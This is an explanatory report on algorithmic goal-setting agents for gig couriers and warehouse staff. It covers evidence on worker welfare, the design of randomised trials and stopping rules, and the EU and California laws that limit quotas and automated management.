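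Few workers seem to be asking for an algorithm to suggest their goals. Abbas and Gadiraju (2022), in *Goal-Setting Behavior of Workers on Crowdsourcing Platforms*, surveyed 105 workers on Mechanical Turk and 100 on Prolific, a similar marketplace popular with academic researchers. Their main work goal was earning money. One person aimed for at least $20 a day and let her hours vary, so a target for hours or tasks would not have suited her. When asked what a goal-management tool should do, 29 people wanted reminders, 25 wanted to see their progress and be able to modify their goals, and only two wanted suggestions. The question was open-ended, so others might have welcomed suggestions without thinking to mention them.

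The survey also shows why a missed or refused goal is a poor measure of ability. When Abbas and Gadiraju asked what kept workers from reaching their goals, 59 mentioned a busy life, often because of childcare, other family duties or errands. Others mentioned chronic illness or disability. If a worker turned down a goal because she had to look after a sick child, an agent that then lowered its estimate of her speed would be wrongly treating a lack of time as slow work.

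### When a worker is free to refuse

Refusals are informative only if workers can refuse safely. Worker C will refuse a goal of 20 if she can do so freely, because accepting it would lower her welfare by 5. If she thinks she would lose more than that in future work by refusing, she will accept, and the agent's data on her will look exactly like its data on B. This can happen even if there is no real threat to her future work, as long as the threat is plausible.

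Workers on Mechanical Turk could reasonably treat a suggested goal as an order, because their access to jobs can depend on their approval records. Abbas and Gadiraju note that customers there have sole power to accept or reject finished work, that unfair rejections are common, and that some workers make protecting their rating a goal in itself. Their own survey was open only to workers with an approval rate of at least 98% and 10,000 approved tasks. People can feel pressure even without a threat. Dierikx and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on reaching their step goals, but acknowledge that some may still have felt obliged to walk.

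Workers are free to refuse a goal only if refusing carries no pay penalty. A courier who turns down a goal should keep the same rate per delivery and the same access to bonuses, though she may earn less because she makes fewer deliveries. If a large bonus depends on accepting the goal, as with the prizes that Bhargava and Hyde studied, the goal is part of the pay system and the operator should not present it as a suggestion.

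Refusing a goal must not lower a worker's ranking, and leaving refusals out of the ranking formula may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose ten couriers each make 16 deliveries a day, and nine accept goals that raise their output to 20. The tenth refuses and still makes 16, but drops from a tie to last place. If the top-ranked couriers get first choice of shifts, she has to choose after the others because she refused, even though the formula doesn't count refusals. Measuring couriers against a fixed standard from before the agent was introduced would avoid this, because the standard would not rise with her colleagues' output.

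Finally, refusals must not affect later offers of work. The goal-setting agent can use them to choose better suggestions, but managers and the systems that assign orders and shifts should not have access to them. Engineers can partly check this by running the assignment system twice on the same courier's record, once with a refusal and once without, and confirming that the offers are identical. Declining should also lead to a day without a goal. Steph's users could negotiate their goal down to 2,000 steps, but they could not go without one. Couriers won't use these protections unless they believe they exist, and a collective agreement that lets their union inspect the system would be more convincing than a notice in the app.

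## Measuring worker welfare and testing the system

Refusals show which goals workers object to in advance. To find out how workers fare after weeks with the agent, an operator has to measure outcomes the agent is not rewarded for and compare them with what would have happened without it.

### What to measure apart from the reward

The main measures of worker welfare are earnings per hour, hours worked, injuries, strain, resignations and workers' own considered judgement. Some of these should be left out of both the agent's reward and its constraints, so that training does not teach the agent to game them.

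A measure of hourly earnings needs a definition of working time that the operator does not choose alone. Uber pays its British drivers for the time they spend travelling to a passenger and carrying one. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that drivers are also working while they are logged in and available. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares hourly pay under both definitions, using records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. In 2023, Uber introduced "dynamic" pricing in London, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. In the following year, hourly pay was lower even by Uber's definition, and drivers spent more of their time waiting for work.

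Most drivers earned less per hour after the pricing change but a few earned more, so an operator should look at the spread of earnings as well as the average. The comparison is limited because drivers volunteered their data through an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, and other things may have changed in the same year. But drivers obtained the records from Uber's own systems by using their legal right to request their data, so the results did not depend on figures Uber chose to publish.

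Injuries are too rare to compare between groups in a short trial. If five in a hundred warehouse workers are injured each year, each group of 200 will have two or three injuries in a twelve-week trial. Operators therefore also need to measure exposure, meaning how much each worker does of whatever causes the injuries. An internal Amazon study in 2021 estimated that workers who fetch items from shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or 194 an hour, before their risk of lower-back injury rose, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. Workers on the forums that Cheon and Erickson studied reported a normal rate of just over 200 items an hour, so if each item takes one such movement, ordinary targets are already around the limit.

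The estimate became public through an investigation by the US Senate HELP Committee, which oversees health and labour policy. The committee reported that Amazon never made a rule to keep workers below the limit, and cited documents that gave the effect on "customer experience" as the reason. Amazon told the committee that the reasons were technical, and said a pilot had shown that the proposed measure was ineffective. Another internal study, reported by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2024), examined two temporary policies from the COVID-19 pandemic. It found that injury risk fell when Amazon gave workers more time off and when it stopped disciplining them for missing speed requirements. These effects are hard to isolate because the pandemic changed much else in warehouses. If the finding about discipline is right, though, the penalty for missing a target can affect safety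 even when the target stays the same.

Average strain and resignation rates can hide what happens to individual workers. *To Each Their Own* (2025), an experiment on telling workers how their peers perform, also covered stress, motivation and whether people wanted the information. It warns that opposite responses can cancel out. If a goal lowers strain by one point for half the couriers and raises it by one point for the rest, the average does not change. An operator should therefore also report how many workers became worse off and by how much.

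The considered judgement is the worker's answer, after several weeks, when asked whether they want to keep the agent's goals. Someone outside management should ask, and workers should have their own figures for pay, hours and strain in front of them when they answer. Their answers can also help distinguish worker B, who is glad of a push to do more, from worker C, who was right to stop early.

### Why satisfaction can mislead

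People can be content with a bad deal, especially if they don't know what a better one would be. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft and recruited 382 players as workers. Each worker had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After every round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Workers rated the fairness of each evaluation. Their answers to questions about enjoyment, effort, pressure and freedom of choice together served as the measure of motivation.

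Workers were randomly divided among four kinds of manager.

| Manager | Average pay per round | Ratings of "advanced" | Fairness and motivation, compared with human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | 46% | – |
| Human with AI advice | 26 cents | 31% | No fall detected |
| AI based on rules | 18 cents | 1% | No fall detected |
| AI trained on crowd workers' ratings | 11 cents | 1% | Both fell |

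The rule-based AI cut pay by about 40% compared with human managers, and the other AI cut it by about 60%. People felt unfairly treated when human managers rated them lower than they had rated themselves. This reaction was weaker with the rule-based AI, possibly because people take less offence at a low rating from a machine. An operator that asked only about fairness and motivation would have found nothing wrong with the rule-based system, despite the lower pay.

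The evidence on motivation is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimated change with the rule-based AI was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.05. That interval includes −0.14, the change Dong and colleagues found with the other AI, so motivation may have fallen as much with both. The result for fairness is clearer, because the estimate was very close to zero and the interval excludes a fall as large as the other AI caused.

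The stakes were also low. The rule-based AI reduced the average worker's earnings by 33 cents over three rounds, and workers also received a fixed payment of $7.80. Most participants were young men, the session lasted about 40 minutes, and workers could not talk to one another and discover that others earned more. Both AI systems rated finished work and set no goals, so the experiment does not show how people respond to an agent's targets. Couriers would surely notice losing 40% of their income, but they might not notice a slow decline of a few percent.

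Well-being and performance can also depend on working conditions in different ways. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* reports a survey of 464 Indian gig workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and parcel delivery. Workers who reported more support from their platform, such as training, fair pay and clear feedback, felt stronger mutual loyalty, which went with higher well-being and performance. The indirect link between support and well-being, through loyalty, was about equally strong however tightly workers felt the algorithm controlled them. The indirect link to performance was weakest among workers who felt a middling level of control, at 0.041, compared with 0.088 among those who felt least controlled and 0.092 among those who felt most controlled.

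*When Algorithms Manage Humans* attributes the dip to systems that restrict workers without making the rules clear, but the questionnaire mainly measured how strict the control felt, not how clear the rules were. Workers also rated their own performance and answered all the questions at one time, so the results cannot establish cause and effect. The stable link to well-being does not mean that tight control is harmless, because tightly controlled workers could be worse off overall and still benefit just as much from support.

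The link between support and well-being also depended on the statistical method. It was negative under a conventional linear model and positive under the paper's more flexible method. An operator that can choose its method after seeing the results can probably find one that favours its agent, so it should publish its analysis plan beforehand.

### Simulation and a silent run

Health researchers face a similar problem when they move from a learned policy to real patients. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* arranges the evidence in six steps: defining the problem properly, checking whether past data can support a comparison, estimating the policy's value from those data, stress testing, trials with people, and monitoring after launch. It recommends that studies state the highest step they have reached. Most learned policies in health care have been evaluated only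 on past records, so it is still unclear whether they would improve care. The ladder is one reviewer's synthesis and not a proven procedure, but its order makes sense for goal setting because each step can rule out bad policies before they affect more people.

To stress test the system, engineers need several models of how workers respond, each with a welfare figure that the agent cannot observe. With only one model, they could miss serious harm. If every simulated worker resembled worker B, a goal of 24 would look harmless, although it makes worker C much worse off at the same output.

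Other models should be pessimistic. In one, fatigue might build up for two months before output falls. In others, workers might hold back to keep later goals low, inflate their counts, or resign after a run of missed goals. The agent should stay within its limits in every model that the operator can't rule out, since a good average could hide a disastrous result in one. Passing these tests is still weak evidence that the agent is safe, because real workers may respond in ways that nobody simulated.

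The agent can then run silently, calculating goals from live data without showing them to workers. Engineers can check whether it sets strange goals after a sick day or a broken scanner, and whether part-time workers get goals meant for full-time ones. Because workers do not see the goals during a silent run, finding out how they respond requires a trial.

### Four groups of workers

A trial should randomly divide workers into at least four groups, all with the same pay rates and the same surveys.

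| Group | Goal | What the comparison identifies |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | None, but the same records of output | The baseline for everyone else |
| Fixed goal | One goal, set by a simple rule and never adapted | Compared with no goal: the effect of an ordinary goal |
| Random goal | Drawn by chance from the agent's menu | Compared with the learned goal: whether the agent chooses better than chance |
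| Learned goal | The agent's choice | Compared with no goal: the full effect of the agent. Compared with the fixed goal: whether learning is worth the trouble |

The group without goals needs the same records because measuring people's output can itself change how they work. Cettolin and colleagues included such a group in their study in Ghana.

Without the fixed and random groups, an operator could credit the algorithm with a gain that any goal would have produced. *Goals, Expectations, and Performance*, an online experiment, found that people did better after they set a goal, but that making the goal easier or harder had no discernible effect once the analysis accounted for what people expected to achieve. According to a programme about the study by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, having a goal improved performance by 6.5%. If workers responded like this, a learned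 goal would beat no goal by 6.5% but do no better than a random goal, and the operator would not need the agent. The studies in which output followed an inverted U suggest that difficulty does matter, so the trial has to include both comparisons.

The random group is also a check on quality, as it was for Lieder and colleagues' goal assistant. The groups must be large. If 10% of workers without goals report severe strain, the trial needs about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% at the usual significance level. A trial with 100 people per group that finds no significant increase in strain is therefore weak evidence that strain hasn't risen.

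### Estimating the response to different goals

Assigning goals at random can also show how output changes as goals get harder. In *Targeting Goals*, Talantceva (2024) registered a plan for such an experiment with 3,000 online participants before collecting the main results. Participants first answer questions about their personality and preferences, then spend ten minutes alternately pressing two keys for points. About a week later, they repeat the task with a randomly chosen goal and get a bonus if they reach it.

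Talantceva took the scores from an earlier study of the same task and split them into five equal groups, from lowest to highest. She randomly assigned each participant to one of these groups and drew a random goal from its range. After a pilot, she raised all the ranges by the average improvement between the two parts. This method sets most goals at levels that people can plausibly reach, and few at levels that everyone or no one would reach.

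Because chance sets the goal, people with high goals are similar on average to people with low ones, and differences in their scores reflect the goals. An analyst can compare people with similar scores in the first part and fit a curve such as

y = a + bg + cg²

where y is the score in the second part and g is the goal. If c is negative, the curve is an inverted U with its peak at g = −b/(2c). With b at 2 and c at −0.05, for example, output peaks at a goal of 20. Fitting separate curves for people with different earlier scores or personalities then shows whether it is worth giving them different goals.

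The same data can also show how welfare varies with the goal. Talantceva's plan includes enjoyment of the task as a secondary outcome. If a welfare score peaks at a goal of 16 and output peaks at 20, every step from 16 to 20 raises output but lowers the worker's welfare. The registration lists no results so far, and the design would need changes for use with employees. The bonus makes it impossible to separate the effect of the goal from that of the money, and each person has only one goal. Some people also get goals far above their ability, so an employer should draw goals only from below its cap.

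### Randomising every day

A courier who responds to a goal in her first week may ignore the same goal in her eighth. Researchers can detect this with a micro-randomised trial, which randomises again at every decision point. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which office workers could get a prompt to stand up, a prompt to walk or nothing every half hour. The researchers measured how much less they sat in the next 30 minutes. Fifty couriers with a new random goal each day would provide 3,000 such comparisons in 60 working days.

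The agent can set goals with unequal probabilities, as long as the operator records them. Suppose an agent chooses between a hard and an easy goal, and the hard one always adds two deliveries. Couriers make 18 deliveries on dry days and 12 on rainy days with the easy goal, and 20 and 14 with the hard one. The agent sets the hard goal on 90% of dry days and 10% of rainy ones. Over 100 dry days and 100 rainy days, couriers average 19.4 deliveries with the hard goal and 12.6 with the easy one, so the hard goal appears to add 6.8. To correct this, the analyst can again use inverse probability weighting, dividing each day's weight by the probability that the agent would set the goal it did that day. The averages become 17 and 15, which gives the true difference of two deliveries.

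That correction fails if the agent comes to set the hard goal on every dry day, because there are then no dry days with an easy goal to compare. The problem is worse when responses change over time. Li and colleagues study habituation, in which a prompt loses its effect through repetition, and recovery, in which the effect returns after a pause. An agent that stops setting a goal while a courier is tired of it will not learn that the goal would work again in a month. The agent therefore has to keep choosing every option with at least some minimum probability.

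Li and colleagues calculate how high that minimum must be to detect a difference between options. With two options, and with effects measured in the same units as the reward, it is

p = (1/T) × [(1 + a)/(1 − a) + 2σ²z²/(NΔ²)]

N is the number of people, T is the number of decisions for each person, σ is the standard deviation of day-to-day variation, and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The letter a, between 0 and 1, is the share of a person's current responsiveness that carries over to the next decision. The value of z is about 2.49 for a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 50 couriers, 60 days, σ = 4 deliveries, Δ = 1 and a = 0.5, the minimum is 12%, or about seven days per courier. With 200 couriers it falls to 7%, so a larger trial can experiment less on each person.

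In simulations based on the office trial, algorithms without a minimum level of exploration earned high rewards but collected too little data to confirm reliably that the prompts worked. Algorithms with a minimum earned high rewards and collected enough data, and they lost less reward than choosing at random. Li and colleagues suggest exploring less when an option is burdensome or risky. For goals, this means the agent should keep experimenting only among those that are already safe, and not return to harmful ones to improve the statistics.

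Daily randomisation is best for measuring a goal's effects over the next few days. Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie (2026), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*, warn that quick responses may not capture long-term success. In a trial to help people stop smoking, for example, tobacco use six months later can matter more than use the next day. Long-term effects are hard to estimate from daily randomisation because so few people receive any particular sequence of goals. With two equally likely goals, a courier has a one in 16,384 chance of getting a given sequence over 14 days. Wolf and colleagues offer a way to stabilise such estimates, but it is simpler to use the four groups for slow outcomes such as resignations, and daily randomisation within the random-goal group for quick ones.

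### When workers affect one another

All of these comparisons assume that one person's goal does not affect anyone else. This can easily be false for couriers, because they compete for orders. Suppose 100 couriers each make 16 deliveries a day and customers place 1,600 orders. Half the couriers get goals and hurry to accept orders, so they make 18 deliveries each while the others make 14. The trial suggests that goals add four deliveries a day per courier, but the total is still 1,600. The couriers without goals have also lost income because of the trial, so their results no longer show what work is like without the agent.

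In a switchback experiment, everyone in a market works with the agent in some periods and without it in others, in an order decided by chance. The main drawback is that this gives few independent assignments. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a higher fare over 20,000 requests. The company picks one fare for each block of 1,000 requests, which leaves only 20 independent assignments. With four weekly blocks, there are only 16 possible orders, so even the most striking result would arise by chance one time in 16, too often for the usual 5% standard.

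Effects can also carry over from one block to the next. Couriers exhausted by a week of hard goals will start the goal-free week tired, which makes that week look worse than it should and the agent look better. Researchers using the analysis that Liu and Zhong propose discard the first part of each stretch, and can test whether effects last longer than they assumed. They also test for anticipation, such as couriers resting on Sunday because they know that goals return on Monday.

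Discarding a day or two of data does not help when outcomes take months to appear. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) concludes that switchbacks are poorly suited to measuring how people such as job posters respond, because their behaviour carries over between periods and results take days to appear. The same problem applies to strain and resignations. To measure these, an operator can assign each city or district to one arrangement for several months, much as Sinchaisri assigned contracts by region for a week at a time. The test would need many districts, because with only a few, a new competitor in one could determine the result.

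### Following people who leave

The results should include everyone who starts the trial, whichever group they are in and however soon they leave, so someone has to contact those who have left. An independent researcher is likely to get franker answers than a former manager, and should pay the workers for their time. The researcher should ask why they left, how their health is and what they earn now, because a courier who left for a better job should not be counted as harmed by the agent.

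Some workers will not answer the final survey, but the operator can still report the range of possible results. Suppose 85 of 100 couriers answer and 17 of them say the goals made their lives worse. The share among all 100 is then between 17%, if none of the missing 15 would agree, and 32%, if all of them would. To narrow that range, the operator has to get answers from more of the missing couriers.

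### A stopping rule that works when output rises

Managers who see output rising will be reluctant to stop a trial, so they should agree on the conditions for stopping it before it begins. A stopping rule needs a measure, a threshold, a schedule of checks and a named person outside the product team with the authority to act on it. It should also specify what happens after the trial stops. Returning to work without goals is safer than letting the agent try lower ones.

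Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. With ten separate weekly surveys, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%. A trial that tests whether the agent raises output should therefore use a stricter standard at each check. It makes sense to accept more false alarms when checking for harm, because losing some output to a needless pause is less serious than missing a problem that can harm someone's health.

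Suppose a delivery platform compares 200 couriers with learned goals and 200 without. Its rule is to pause the agent if the check after eight weeks meets two conditions. The share of couriers reporting severe strain must be at least five percentage points higher in the group with goals, and the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval for the difference must be above zero. The survey includes couriers who have left, and all of them reply.

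| After eight weeks | No goal | Learned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per week | 80 | 86 |
| Hours online per week | 40 | 44 |
| Earnings per week, at $5 per delivery | $400 | $430 |
| Earnings per hour online | $10.00 | $9.77 |
| Satisfaction with the app, out of 5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Couriers who have left | 8 | 14 |
| Severe strain, active couriers | 17 of 192 (8.9%) | 24 of 186 (12.9%) |
| Severe strain, everyone who started | 20 of 200 (10%) | 34 of 200 (17%) |

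Deliveries and weekly earnings are both up 7.5%, and satisfaction is slightly higher. But severe strain is seven percentage points more common with the agent, and the lower limit of the interval is about 2.6 points, which triggers the rule. Data from active couriers alone would not have triggered it, because the difference among them is only four points. Ten of the 14 people who left the learned-goal group reported severe strain.

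Couriers earn $30 more a week but work four extra hours for it, which comes to $7.50 an hour, less than their usual rate. Some may still consider the money worth the strain, and the platform can find out by asking for their considered judgement during the pause, when the goals aren't adding to that strain. It can then test a lower cap or offer goals only to couriers who want them. Either change needs a new trial, because the one that just ended tested a different system.

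After launch, the platform should keep the rule in force and leave a small, randomly chosen group without goals, so that it can separate the effects of the goals from those of fuel prices or weather, which also change how hard the work is. That group should rotate every few months so that any benefit or harm from the goals does not always fall on the same people.

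## Legal duties and the role of worker representatives

The caps, trials and stopping rules described so far are voluntary unless a law requires them. Suppose a company uses one agent to set daily order targets for couriers on its delivery app and hourly picking targets for employees in its warehouses. In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers work organised through apps. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. In California, a 2021 law called AB 701 limits warehouse quotas.

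| Rule | Workers covered | Applies from | Agent's reward | Targets | Notice and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Couriers | 2 December 2026, where countries have adopted it | Bars some data | No undue pressure on employed couriers | Both |
| GDPR | Both groups | May 2018 | Restricts health data | No limit | Notice; review of some automated decisions |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Probably both | December 2027 | Only through risk management | Only through risk management | Notice and human oversight |
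| EU health and safety law | Employees | Already in force | No limit | Employer must assess and prevent risks | Consultation |
| AB 701 | Staff of large California warehouses | January 2022 | No limit | Must leave time for breaks and safe work | Notice and access to data |

### Which couriers the directive protects

The Platform Work Directive applies to services that customers request at least partly online, that depend on organising individuals' paid work, and that use automated systems to monitor those individuals or make decisions about them. The delivery app fits this definition. A warehouse with employees on ordinary shifts generally does not, because the directive requires a platform to play a significant role in matching customers' requests with people available for a specific task.

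Employed couriers get more protection than self-employed ones. The rules on data, notice and human review cover both groups, although self-employed couriers who count as business users under another EU law must rely on that law for reviews. The ban on undue pressure and the right to consultation apply only to couriers in an employment relationship. Countries must presume such a relationship if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

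The agent can be part of the evidence on whether a worker is an employee, because authorities must consider how a platform uses automated systems to organise work. If the platform assigns a courier 20 deliveries and penalises her for missing the target, she can use that as evidence that she is an employee. A suggestion she can refuse without penalty is weaker evidence. A platform that wants to keep its couriers self-employed therefore has a legal reason to let them refuse goals.

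### Data the agent may not use

The directive affects the agent's reward mainly through its privacy rules. A platform may not use automated systems to process data on a courier's emotional or psychological state, infer her state of health, or collect data about her while she is neither working nor offering to work. The directive makes no exception for systems meant to protect workers.

An agent therefore could not take couriers' moods into account, as Yu and colleagues' scheduler does, or earn a reward for lowering their stress scores. It also could not use strain questionnaires to enforce a floor under measured welfare. It is less clear whether the agent could use reports of physical tiredness. A report of tired legs is not obviously psychological, but the platform could not use it to infer that a courier is ill. The AI Act's limits are different. Since February 2025 it has banned most AI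 that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices, but under its preamble fatigue does not count as an emotion.

The ban makes sense because a platform that knew which couriers were anxious about money could set them harder targets. But it also makes simple limits more attractive than sophisticated ones, because a cap on goals or a compulsory break requires only counts of tasks and hours. An outside researcher could still survey couriers about strain and give managers the overall results, which seems compatible with the ban if no individual answers reach the agent.

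### What couriers can find out and contest

The platform must tell a courier by her first working day which data and main parameters its decision-making system uses, how important each one is, and how her own behaviour influences the results. If a good day raises later targets, the platform must disclose this, even though some couriers may then work less to keep their targets down.

The notice might still leave out the reward. The directive requires platforms to state the aim of monitoring systems, but its list of disclosures for decision-making systems does not mention an aim. That list includes the kinds of decision the system makes, the data and main parameters it uses, and the grounds for decisions such as suspending an account. A platform could disclose that targets depend on recent deliveries, hours online and the weather without adding that the agent chooses whichever target produces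 the most deliveries. The text leaves unclear whether the reward counts as a main parameter, though one could argue that it is the most important one.

A courier can ask for an explanation of any decision by such a system, discuss it with a trained contact person and request a review. The platform has two weeks to reply, by which time she may have received 14 more targets. The right will therefore be more useful for challenging the rule behind several months of targets than a single target, and the directive's preamble refers to explaining "a set of decisions". A target with no effect on pay or discipline may not affect her significantly enough to count as such a decision. The platform would still have to disclose it, because it must give notice of automated decisions that affect people "in any manner".

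The agent may set targets on its own, but only a human may suspend a courier's account for missing them. Every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its automated decisions affect couriers, with their representatives taking part. An agent that updates its policy every night would do so about 730 times between evaluations.

### When a target puts undue pressure on workers

The strongest limit on targets is the directive's ban on using automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on employed couriers or endanger their physical or mental health. The ban covers even systems with minor effects, so a platform cannot avoid it by calling a target a suggestion. Platforms must also assess the risk of accidents, strain and psychological harm, and take measures to prevent them.

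The directive does not define undue pressure, so courts will have to decide how hard a target can be. A trial comparing couriers with and without goals could provide evidence. If a platform found severe strain among 17% of couriers with goals and 10% of those without, as in the earlier example, it would struggle to justify keeping the goals.

Enforcement may be weaker for undue pressure on workers than for privacy. Breaches of the rules on data, notice, oversight and review can bring fines up to the highest GDPR limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For undue pressure, each country sets its own penalties, which only have to be effective, dissuasive and proportionate.

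### Where couriers can use these rights

A directive binds governments, so couriers generally cannot enforce it against a private company until their country writes it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive.

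*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that about half of the other countries were debating legislation the day before the deadline. The Czech government expects the main provisions of its bill to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). Germany was further behind. *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Eurofound, 2026) reports that the government had published no draft by late September, when the chamber representing the German states asked it for a bill.

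*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, urged countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". Some new laws may leave workers worse off. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports unions' warnings that certain governments plan to weaken existing labour laws. The directive forbids governments to use it to justify reducing protection.

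### Rules for the warehouse

In the company's European warehouses, staff have to rely on more general laws. Under the GDPR, a picker can obtain a copy of her data, as the Uber drivers in Binns and colleagues' study did. If a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, she can request human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. A target probably does not count as such a decision if she can miss it without consequences, but it might if it determines her pay or can lead to her dismissal.

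The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if employers use it to allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or to evaluate performance. An agent that sets targets from each picker's records very likely qualifies. Its developer must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the employer must assign competent people to oversee it and inform staff before using it. The developer's duty could cover the design of the reward, since exhausting targets are a foreseeable result of rewarding output alone. The EU originally planned to apply these rules from August 2026, but *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) gives the current date as December 2027.

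The AI Act may not cover simpler tools. Adams and colleagues' percentile rule is a formula that people wrote in full, so it may not count as AI, even though an employer could use it to set equally demanding targets. The Platform Work Directive covers automated systems whether or not they count as AI, but only on platforms.

California's AB 701 directly regulates quotas at employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. It defines a quota as a required speed or amount of work that an employee can be punished for missing. Employers must give each new hire a written description of each quota and the possible penalties, and may not punish anyone for missing an undisclosed quota. A worker who believes a quota has made her miss breaks or work unsafely can request the last 90 days of her own speed data. If the employer punishes her within 90 days of such a request,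 the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

Employers also may not require a quota that prevents workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety laws. Suppose the agent sets a target of 200 items an hour over eight working hours, and a picker makes two ten-minute trips to the bathroom. She then has to pick 1,600 items in seven hours and 40 minutes, or about 209 an hour. If she can meet the target only by skipping those trips, the target is unlawful. The employer could fix this by excluding the 20 minutes from the working time used to calculate the target.

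AB 701 sets no maximum speed. A target of 210 items an hour can leave time for every break and still exceed the 194 movements an hour at which Amazon's internal study estimated that the risk of back injury rises. Such a target would be unlawful only if the pace broke a safety rule. The law also does not cover targets that workers cannot be punished for missing, however much pressure they feel to meet them.

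A learned target may also have no fixed value to disclose. In 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas and compared employees with their colleagues. An operator whose agent sets a new target every morning might make a similar argument. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed their own warehouse-quota laws.

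### Punishment by software in America and Europe

Employers in Europe and America differ most in what they use such software for. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed managers at 6,047 firms in the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan between June and August 2024. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports these results:

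| Firms that use software to | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Show colleagues a performance leaderboard | About 50% | 7% |

Overall adoption was much closer, with about 90% of American firms using some software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 76% to 81% in the four European countries. The OECD attributes the gap in how firms use this software to regulation. That is plausible, but a comparison of countries cannot separate the effect of law from that of unions or management customs. The survey also took place before the Platform Work Directive's deadline and the AI Act's high-risk rules, so any legal effect came from older laws. Most of the tools were not AI, so the AI Act would not cover many of them.

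### What representatives can change

A platform must consult the representatives of its employed couriers before it introduces or substantially changes a decision-making system. The representatives can bring an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. They can also ask for couriers' average hours and income, which would help them check whether higher targets have lowered hourly pay.

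An expert could find out what the agent is rewarded for, the highest target it can set, and whether it re-estimates a courier's baseline from days when she already had a goal. Representatives could then negotiate an agreement that freezes the baseline, caps the targets and keeps refusals out of the shift-allocation system. However, the directive guarantees only consultation, so the platform can go ahead without their agreement. German works councils, which employees elect, have a stronger right, because an employer needs their agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, to introduce technology that monitors performance.

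Pannini and Benassi's study of British call centres shows how little influence representatives can have without such a right. Their survey of more than 700 workers in November 2025 found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance had their voices constantly recorded, typically with software that also assessed the emotional tone of calls (sentiment analysis). Union representatives they interviewed in eight call centres said that these sentiment scores could change variable pay by up to 40%.

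Some workers saw their scores drop without explanation. They could not see the criteria, and many managers understood little about how the software worked. Some call centres let employees ask a manager to review a bad score, but in others this was difficult. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores and managers could correct them, though those workplaces may also have been better run in other ways. Management often consulted staff only after deciding to adopt the system, when staff could influence little.

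Involving workers earlier may do employers little harm. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, which found that consulting workers improved job quality while preserving productivity gains. Three firms are too few to establish a general rule, and German managers are used to negotiating with works councils, but the result suggests that firms can involve their staff without giving up productivity.

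### The dispute over a new law

Aloisi and De Stefano argue that an employer can follow data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets. If the agent raises a Hamburg picker's target from 180 to 220 items an hour, the employer can explain which data it used, give her a copy, have a manager review the decision and still keep the target at 220. The argument is weaker for employed couriers, since the directive bans undue pressure on them. General health and safety law also requires the Hamburg employer to assess and prevent risks, but it sets no maximum pace of work.

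Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), an article from the Finnish unions' Brussels office, cites a European survey in which 19% of workers said that software monitored their performance. Monitoring was associated with poorer health and well-being, though the survey cannot show that monitoring was the cause.

Aloisi and De Stefano want the Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act to extend protection to all workplaces. Employers would have to assess risks before and during use, offer independent human review and suspend harmful systems. These duties would limit targets only if the assessments covered the pace of work and someone could enforce the findings. Aloisi and De Stefano also want collective bargaining to cover how employers design and introduce the systems.

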